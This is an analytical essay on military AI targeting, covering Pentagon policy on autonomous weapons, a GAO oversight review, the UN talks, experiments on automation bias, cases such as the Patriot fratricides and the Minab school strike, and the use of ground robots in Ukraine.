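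The memorandum gives some idea of what the revision might look like. The new directive must be consistent with policies of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and of using AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for keeping AI use lawful, but it doesn't repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon would meet that definition if a person could watch it and stop it, even if that person did not approve any attack in advance.

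Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon a week after the order. He worried that a rushed revision would weaken testing and lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries, and that an enemy might provoke such accidents so that the allies would close their bases to US forces. He also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by recommendations from decision-support systems, which the 2023 directive does not cover. Horowitz is less worried about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The military's interest in reliability is a good reason to expect weapons to hit what their users intend, but it is less reassuring about what users will choose to target or how carefully they will choose. Horowitz himself would like Congress to put the human role into law.

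### AI that acts while a person watches

The Pentagon had already revised its separate doctrine on how US forces choose targets, approving the new version in April 2026 without announcing it. *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes a new chapter on the future. The chapter contrasts today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

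In the earlier terms, this means moving people from in the loop to on the loop. The officer with 80 recommendations might have the same amount of time, but the default would change. Today, if he is called to the telephone for 45 seconds, the building on his screen is not struck. If the AI initiated attacks and he only monitored them, the strike would go ahead unless he stopped it. An overworked officer's failure to act, which today means missing an enemy, might then kill civilians.

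The doctrine describes a possible future, which is different from authorising it. The document also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war, and includes new material on reducing civilian harm. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A longer version of the Bloomberg story, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, includes the Pentagon's reply that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply and the doctrine can both be accurate, since one is about the present and the other about the future. (The Phalanx already fires by itself, so the reply must use "AI" in a sense that leaves older automatic weapons out.)

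The latest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018. The public can't read the current one, so it is difficult to know how much these warnings limit the plan.

### Ten projects under review

Applying a standard also takes staff. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon applies its guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance includes six tenets from a 2021 memo. They are not binding, and they cover matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring.

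GAO asked officials from ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and helping commanders make tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives the main results:

| Answer | Officials out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment | 6 |
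| The project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 |

The six teams that had identified risks may be the most reassuring group, because every targeting tool has risks and a team that has found none may not have looked. The three that didn't know about monitoring are more worrying, because monitoring is how an army would learn that civilians had bought coaches in the wrong colour. It isn't entirely clear how bad the answer about requirements is. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) puts it more strongly, reporting that in four cases no requirements matched the tenets.

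Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, since the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the ten were still at an early stage, but most teams had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets. The survey also relied on what officials said about their own projects, which probably makes the results too favourable.

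The evidence about staffing is firmer. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts in February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to hire more people during a reorganisation. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

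These shortages matter more under a flexible standard than under a fixed one. A non-expert could enforce a fixed rule, such as a 30-minute limit on how long a weapon may search. Deciding what is "appropriate" for each of several hundred systems takes experts, and the office meant to provide some of those experts had only three.

### The UN conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to finish a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Their review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, and the talks continued until the early morning of the 21st.

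More than 100 states favour a new treaty, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays reports by the Guardian and the Associated Press. Russia drew out the talks to obstruct stricter limits, and the United States also opposed binding rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents. Because the convention works by consensus, a few governments were able to block the majority.

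Few armies depend more on weapons of this kind than Ukraine's, yet Ukraine was among the states that supported a binding protocol or were willing to accept one. Its position is evidence against the idea that no country at war could accept legal limits, although Ukraine might have insisted on wording that did not restrict its own drones.

Among the opponents, Russia had argued in earlier rounds that the existing law of war is sufficient. The United States had made a similar argument, adding that autonomy could make attacks more precise and spare civilians, so a ban could do harm. Both countries are also competing with rivals who are building such weapons. The claim about existing law is partly right, because distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every attack. But as the munition over the farmland shows, those principles don't settle how long a weapon may search on its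 own or whether someone must be able to call it off. Governments that accept all three principles still disagree about both questions.

The conference agreed on a two-year process. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop an "instrument" and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate gave no clear path to a treaty.

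The campaigners' complaint seems fair. The experts now have a deadline and a text to produce, which makes some agreement by 2028 more likely. But if they recommend a binding protocol, it will face the same consensus rule and probably the same opponents. A declaration without legal force would be easier to agree on, but states could interpret its words as loosely as they now interpret "appropriate".

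The majority could also negotiate elsewhere. In October 2026, according to the ICRC, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. Groups of willing states have gone outside the convention before, to agree treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, the United States and Israel joined neither. A treaty made in the same way on autonomous weapons wouldn't bind the states most able to build them. It might still make such weapons less respectable and harder to sell, but that pressure has limits. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the mine treaty because they fear Russia.

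The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, so even a strict treaty could ban an autonomous munition used over farmland without restricting a system that gives an officer at headquarters 80 recommendations an hour.

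## Do people still judge when a machine recommends the target?

When critics object to AI targeting, American officials point to the humans who approve the targets. An officer with 45 seconds to approve each target still counts as a human in the loop. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring of 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026). *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, which reports his statement, adds that the law holds commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. Much therefore depends on how often the person approving a target notices that the machine is wrong.

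### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. It can cause errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, as when an analyst confirms a machine's identification of a bus as a troop carrier. It can also cause errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

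Aversion to automated systems can also kill civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, the warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

An experiment can detect either tendency by asking people for their own answer first, then showing them advice that contradicts it and letting them change their minds. Counting mistakes isn't enough, because a person who approves a wrong target might have made the same mistake without the machine.

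| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person switches | Good use of advice | Automation bias |
| The person keeps the first answer | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

If the advice agrees with the first answer, the person has no reason to switch, and keeping the answer shows neither bias nor aversion.

### The nine-country experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. (Michael Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive.) Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right.

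In the ten rounds that followed, participants had 7 or 10 seconds, and the pictures hid some of the aircraft's features. After they answered, a "team member" usually gave a recommendation. The researchers varied at random whether this was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was correct. Participants could then change their answer. In about one round in nine, they got no advice and couldn't change their answer.

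Participants changed their answers 23% of the time when they received advice. They did so more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. They followed the human more than the AI when the advisers were described as well tested, but followed the AI more when the advisers were described as still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people's chance of switching after AI advice rose and then fell as their background in AI increased. They measured background with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. The chance was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. The researchers had predicted this curve from the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

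The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one. The task was also so hard that participants did barely better than guessing in practice, getting an average of 2.65 rounds right out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer, so taking advice may have been sensible. The results fit this explanation, since people who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right.

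Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft. They could check this assumption with the West Point study.

### The cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

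They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all those rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
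| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all those rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The fifth row is the most useful for judging a safeguard, because it covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. It adjusts for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in it. The 95% interval is 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, so the cadets were probably harder to mislead, although their result rests on only 20 errors.

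It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain it, but say they can't prove this. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, and the adjustment for skill may not remove that advantage, because five practice rounds are a rough measure. Background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis included the other factors. The two groups also took the survey in different years, 2022 and 2025, and AI changed a lot in between.

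The last row of the table is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues conclude from it that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, and that the cadets do so as much as anyone. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, would produce about 524 rounds with advice, and the analysis includes nearly all of them (516). Since the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, it should have differed from the cadet's answer in only about half. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept her answer would then be counted as rejecting correct advice. If the cadets were about as accurate as they were in practice, such rounds would make up most of the 44.4%.

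Because of this problem, both groups' true rates of abandoning a right answer are probably higher than 18.2% and 8.3%. The problem does not explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, because they probably gave more right first answers and so had more chances to abandon one.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration, since a tested system deserves more trust, but the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right than the other one. The cadets were responding to a claim about quality that they couldn't check, and an analyst whose screen shows a confidence score is in the same position.

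Both experiments measured errors of commission but not errors of omission. In both, participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees a yellow box and a label from the start. The experiments may therefore understate automation bias in real targeting. No lives depended on the answers, which could have made participants more careless, or less careless because they were under less stress.

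### What happens to 100 errors

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors approves 40 wrong targets. If his catch rate falls to 20%, he approves 80, although every target on the final list still has a person's approval.

His catch rate could fall that far without any automation bias. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes and catches 60% of errors. Checking all 1,000 recommendations would take 83 hours. If he has only 28 hours, he can check about a third of them. If he approves the rest unread, he catches a third of 60%, or 20%, of the errors.

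Increasing the number of targets therefore leaves more errors after review than the machine's error rate alone would lead one to expect. Suppose the same headquarters used to produce 100 targets in those 28 hours, of which 10 were wrong, and the reviewer had time to check them all. After his review, 4 wrong targets remained. With the software, 80 remain, so ten times as many targets produce twenty times as many errors.

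*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites research showing that automation bias grows under the pressure and stress common in war. A hurried reviewer may check each target less critically, as well as checking fewer targets.

A confidence score could help him decide which recommendations to check. Suppose he checks the third with the lowest scores, and 80 of the 100 errors are among them. He catches 48 errors and leaves 52, far fewer than the 80 he would leave by checking a third at random. But the score may not reflect the cause of an error. If old data lead the software to give high scores to wrong recommendations, as happened with the green coach, perhaps only 10 of the errors have low scores. He then catches 6 and leaves 94, which is worse than checking at random.

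Better software doesn't necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If engineers cut the number of wrong recommendations from 100 to 50, but reviewers grow so used to correct ones that they catch only 20% of the wrong ones instead of 60%, 40 errors still get through.

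A reviewer can also reject too many targets. One who rejected everything would catch every error but make the software useless. If a suspicious reviewer rejected a tenth of the 900 correct targets, the army would lose 90 of them, and some of those could go on to kill its soldiers. An army can't tell how good its reviewers are without knowing both how often they reject wrong targets and how often they reject correct ones.

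### The Patriot shootings of 2003

People deferred to targeting systems before those systems used machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, the system classified a British Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a Patriot missile hit the jet, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

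These facts are undisputed. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the deaths partly to failures in the Patriot's tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. An error by the automated system started each chain of events, and the established practice of favouring the automated settings contributed to it.

In the Tornado case, the crew had about a minute to decide, and they believed a missile was flying towards them, so waiting seemed likely to get them killed. But a planner who approves a building as a target from a distant headquarters could usually take longer at little risk to himself.

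The army's practice of relying on the automated settings matters as much as the minute. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell operators to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, an operator who does so is following orders. The fault then lies with whoever wrote the procedures, not with automation bias in the operator.

### What is known about Lavender

The best-known allegation of weak human review concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that, according to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90% of the time. After that, they said, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before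 approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. The army therefore acknowledges that a system called Lavender exists and is used in intelligence work, but what it computed, how often it was wrong and how long people spent on its output remain in dispute.

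Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the report that reviewers had only seconds to review each target was probably wrong. They think what happened reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

The two accounts put the failure in different places. If the officers were right, a 20-second check that a target is male would catch women whom the system had marked by mistake, but almost none of the wrongly marked men. If 10% of 37,000 people were marked wrongly, later checks would have to find up to 3,700 people, although not everyone on such a list is attacked. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the reviewers may have had more time, but someone above them had already decided how sure the army needed to be that a person was a militant. Even careful reviewers couldn't correct that threshold, because they had orders to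 apply it. Both accounts could be true, and outsiders can't tell without the army's records.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Pentagon investigators put the number of children killed at 123, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays a Bloomberg report from September 2026. A UN-backed fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead in all, and Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children died.

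Within two weeks, more than 120 House Democrats had asked Hegseth whether Maven identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports both their letter and a statement by the head of US Central Command, who had confirmed only that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools". The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not released its results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Most of what is publicly known about the AI comes from officials who later described the investigation anonymously to Bloomberg.

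| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Analysts identified Tomahawk fragments, and the US has not disputed responsibility |
| The site had visibly become a school years earlier | Commercial satellite images from 2017 and 2018 |
| The main targeting database was out of date | Officials familiar with the investigation |
| Some staff relied too heavily on Maven to spot old or conflicting intelligence | Anonymous officials; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
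| Maven malfunctioned, or an AI system chose the school | No public evidence |

The building was once part of a military compound. By 2017 a wall separated it from the base, and images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database planners used to develop targets. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that reviewers looked at the building again in later years without updating the database.

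So the original error was human and predated the AI. Errors like it have also killed people without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for another building and their databases didn't show that the embassy had moved there.

In the officials' account, AI played a narrower role. They told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't. If so, those staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound. Neither experiment on aircraft identification measured that kind of error.

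Maven's speed may also have contributed to the Minab school strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites people familiar with the review who said Maven helped cut much of the work staff did to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. However, officials attributed the shortage of time to the administration's order for an overwhelming assault, so people chose the pace, though the software made it easier to reach. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and suggest safer ways to attack, and no member of those teams reviewed the Minab site.

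Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company may be right that its software did what it was built to do. That doesn't contradict the officials, since people can rely too heavily on a system that works as intended if they expect it to do something it wasn't meant to do.

Sources also told Lyngaas that AI tools including Anthropic's Claude had helped to flag potential targets in the war, but that doesn't show that any of them flagged this school. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and this conclusion doesn't depend on whether an AI tool flagged the school. The White House rejects that finding.

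Bode warns that focusing on the human at the end of the process draws attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. A person can exercise very good judgement and still approve the wrong target if the database mislabels a building as a barracks.

### The hearing on speed

On 16 September, six and a half months after the strike, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on the human rights and humanitarian effects of military AI (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, and critics warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

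The example of the reviewer with 28 hours makes the warning plausible, but its numbers are invented, so it can't show how quickly real reviewers' catch rates fall. There is also a serious case for speed. Soldiers have long held that the side that observes, decides and acts faster has an advantage, and a launcher that an army fails to hit in time may fire on its troops or on a city. This argument is strong for mobile launchers but much weaker for buildings, where another hour of checking would usually do little harm. An army could therefore set different minimum checking times for different kinds of target, and keep its fastest procedures for those that can move or shoot.

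### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Armies mention training more than any other remedy. The gap between cadets and the public is encouraging, but training may not have caused it, because West Point also selects its students. If the curve found in the nine-country experiment is right, operators who learn a little about AI may come to rely on it more than operators who know nothing. That is a reason for caution about short courses, such as the eight-hour standard course the US Army plans for Maven.

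More direct evidence comes from a laboratory flight simulation. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias beforehand. This reduced errors of commission (following wrong automated advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems the automation didn't flag). If that result holds for targeting, training would help an analyst question a false label, but it would have done less for staff who were waiting for a warning about Minab.

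In the same experiment, two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem that the automation hadn't flagged. This is disappointing, because a second check can remove many errors when the reviewers work independently. If each reviewer catches 60% of the errors, only 16 out of 100 remain, compared with 40 if the second reviewer merely trusts the first.

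The crews worked together, however, so the result is evidence against adding a colleague but not against independent checking. An independent reviewer must not know the first reviewer's answer, and should preferably use different information. At Minab, a second person consulting the same database would have seen the same barracks, but a specialist looking at recent satellite images would have had a good chance of noticing the football pitch. The teams that the Pentagon cut could have supplied such a check, though they might not have reached this site in time.

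Palantir has since added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tool told Bloomberg that it had found some anomalies. It is useful if it can check records that the planners' database lacks. But it also gives staff more reason to expect the software to warn them, and the next error may be one it doesn't detect.

Forced delay and hiding the machine's answer have some experimental support, though from a non-military task. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to change meals so that they contained fewer carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, some had to choose before they saw it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing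 the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so officers would probably dislike them too.

A review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, also found that the most effective designs prompt people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Simple explanations can increase misplaced trust. An explanation such as "long, boxy vehicle on a military road" might only make the analyst more confident that the green coach is a troop carrier.

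A delay of thirty seconds for each of 1,000 recommendations adds more than eight hours of review time, which is wasted if the reviewer has only the same blurred frame to look at. It would be more useful to require a specific action, such as opening an image from the past month, before the approval button works.

Hiding the software's answer until the analyst has made his own judgement is easier, but it suits only part of the job. An analyst can classify a vehicle before he sees the software's label, but he needs the software's help to search a year's satellite imagery. If he receives only images that the software has flagged as containing a target, he knows its answer before he starts. The army could fix this by mixing in images that the software had cleared. Participants in the West Point and nine-country experiments didn't see the advice at first, but neither experiment included a group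 that saw it from the start, so they don't show how much hiding it helps.

No armed force appears to have published a trial of any of these remedies on people who approve real targets. Such a trial needn't be difficult. Airports already insert false images of weapons into X-rays of bags to test their screeners. An army could do the same in exercises, adding 50 recommendations that it knows to be wrong to a list of 1,000 and measuring the share of the 50 that reviewers catch. It could then repeat the exercise with a delay, a hidden label or an independent second reviewer to see which of them raises that share.

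## Should machines replace soldiers in combat?

The Pentagon plans a new military command to spread drones and robots through the US armed forces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, arguing that war is changing faster than the Pentagon can buy equipment for it (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). The US has 11 such commands and last created one in 2019, for space (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026).

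The command is still only a plan, and a team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) cites an internal memo he obtained that sets a deadline of 7 January for nominating a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for an initial capability. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new command by law. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it himself, though some of the procurement powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

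The Pentagon launched an earlier programme, Replicator, in 2023 to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the programme fell short and that its software often failed to identify targets in field exercises. The new team's leaders say the Pentagon will choose which systems to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and combat (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*).

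These plans don't specify how many soldiers machines would replace. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan* reports that Hegseth answered "both" when asked whether the Pentagon should equip its troops with AI or replace them with autonomous systems.

### Robots in Ukraine, plans in Britain

Ukraine is already replacing soldiers in some tasks. Its ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, compared with 7,511 in January, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most were supply runs, because Russian drones have made it too dangerous to drive ordinary vehicles near the front. (Units earn points towards new equipment for each successful mission, so they have good reason to log every one.)

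The larger figures for Ukraine's use of ground robots are targets. Ukraine wants to build 50,000 of them in 2026 and had contracted half by the middle of the year. Its defence minister wants robots to handle all front-line supply, according to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026). Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, aims to replace about a third of his front-line troops with robots by the end of the year (Mint's *Unmanned frontline*, relaying Reuters). He said in another interview that the share could reach 80% in the near future (HotNews.ro's *Ucraina pregătește o nouă revoluție tehnologică pentru forțele sale*, 2026). There appears to be no public figure for how many soldiers his corps has withdrawn.

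Robots carry supplies more often than they attack. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) describes an early assault near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 that used dozens of ground robots and drones. In April 2026 President Zelensky said that machines had captured a Russian position without infantry. Results since then have been mixed. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an attack that Russian drones defeated. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* traces this account to Russian sources.

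Human operators control many of these robots. The Termit, for example, can carry a machine gun that an operator fires from a distance. An army can therefore take soldiers out of danger without letting a machine decide whom to kill, and the arguments for protecting soldiers this way often don't support giving machines that decision.

Britain plans to keep its soldiers and add more machines alongside them. The UK government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) describes drones and autonomy as "complementing" tanks and artillery. The Review, as quoted by Army Technology, sets out an expected "20-40-40" mix for the Army: 20% crewed platforms, 40% reusable platforms controlled from the crewed ones, such as drones that survive repeated missions, and 40% "consumables". These are shares of equipment, not people, and the consumables include shells and rockets, which never had crews. The Review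 found no scope for cutting the number of trained regulars, according to the House of Lords Library (2026), and called for an army of at least 100,000, including 73,000 regulars (Janes).

Spending may not match the mix. General Roly Walker, the head of the Army, wanted to spend half of the budget for these systems on the crewed fifth (Fiorenza, 2025, *UK Chief of General Staff pitches British Army Growth through Transformation*). A year after the Review, its co-author General Richard Barrons said the Army had money for "about the first 20%" (Forces News, *Strategic Defence Review hailed as transformative*).

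### A risk that serves no purpose

The philosopher Bradley Strawser gives the best moral argument for taking soldiers out of danger. In *Moral Predators* (2010), he argues that a commander who orders someone to pursue a good aim must not expose that person to a risk of death unless the risk helps achieve the aim and no safer means would work as well. Armies already accept this for bomb disposal. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as an engineer can, an officer who sends the engineer risks the engineer's life for nothing. Strawser concludes that an army fighting a just war has a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft wherever they work as well as crewed ones.

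A supply run shows how the principle works when the machine is less reliable. Suppose that two soldiers on foot reach a forward position 95% of the time, with a 2% chance that one of them dies, while a robot gets through only 80% of the time. If an officer sends two robots that fail independently, at least one arrives 96% of the time, so risking the soldiers achieves nothing that sending a second robot wouldn't. But if a single jammer would stop both robots, sending two is no better than sending one, and the risk to the soldiers may serve a purpose.

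Strawser's principle has conditions that matter more in an assault. The cause has to be just, so the principle doesn't require an unjust invader to use robots. The safer means also mustn't wrong anyone else, so an officer can't protect her soldiers by using a machine that kills more civilians. And some risks are useful, because a patrol that walks through a village may learn which house is a clinic, something a drone overhead might miss.

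The principle also gives less support to autonomous weapons than to remote ones. Strawser was writing about remotely piloted aircraft, and he is one of the three philosophers who later argued that an autonomous weapon can't kill for the right reasons. While the radio link works, a remote weapon keeps the infantry safe and an operator in a bunker still makes the decision. The principle starts to favour autonomy when jamming breaks the link and the army would otherwise have to send a person. But an army may have other ways to deal with jamming, such as the drones that both sides in Ukraine fly on fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming can't affect.

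### Speed and the shortage of soldiers

War on the Rocks' *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (2025) compares armies that fail to adopt AI agents with horse cavalry fighting tanks. Agents are programs that can carry out a series of tasks by themselves. The article predicts that small staffs with agents will plan faster than large staffs without them. Two of its three authors are executives at Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon, and they acknowledge their commercial interest.

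Speed matters most when the target is a fast machine. A drone flying at 40 metres a second covers 400 metres in ten seconds. If ten of them come at once, a gunner has one second for each. This is a very good reason to let a gun fire by itself, as the Phalanx does, but it isn't yet a reason to let a machine choose which people to kill. Infantry in a trench will usually still be there in a minute, which gives a person time to decide, though a crewed missile launcher may have fired by then.

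Faster decisions also give an advantage only over a slower enemy. If both sides cut their decisions from ten minutes to one, neither gains an advantage, and each has nine fewer minutes to discover that the aircraft on its radar is an airliner. In 2023, ABC News' *Pentagon steps on AI accelerator as age of lethal autonomy looms* reported that experts expected faster machines to push people into supervisory roles, although officials insisted that humans would stay in control. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a similar future.

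The shortage of soldiers is a more pressing argument for Ukraine, which has a front of about 1,200 kilometres and a much smaller population than Russia. A commander of a robot unit told News Anyway that the Ukrainian army couldn't exist without these machines. Without them, Ukraine would have to conscript more people, keep exhausted soldiers at the front for longer, or give up ground. These are serious moral harms for a country defending itself, and anyone who opposes using robots there should say which of these harms Ukraine ought to accept.

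However, an invader can also run short of soldiers, and robots would help it too, so the strength of the argument depends on whether the war is justified. The argument also applies to some jobs more than others, since Reuters notes that robots' limited mobility and production still leave many battlefield tasks to infantry.

### If the enemy automates anyway

Russia also uses ground robots. Ukraine's defence ministry says Ukrainian forces hit 4,073 of them between January and 23 November 2026 (Fraza, *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів*, 2026). The Ukrainian General Staff's count is lower, at 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, 2026). On either count, Russia has sent thousands of machines to do work that soldiers used to do.

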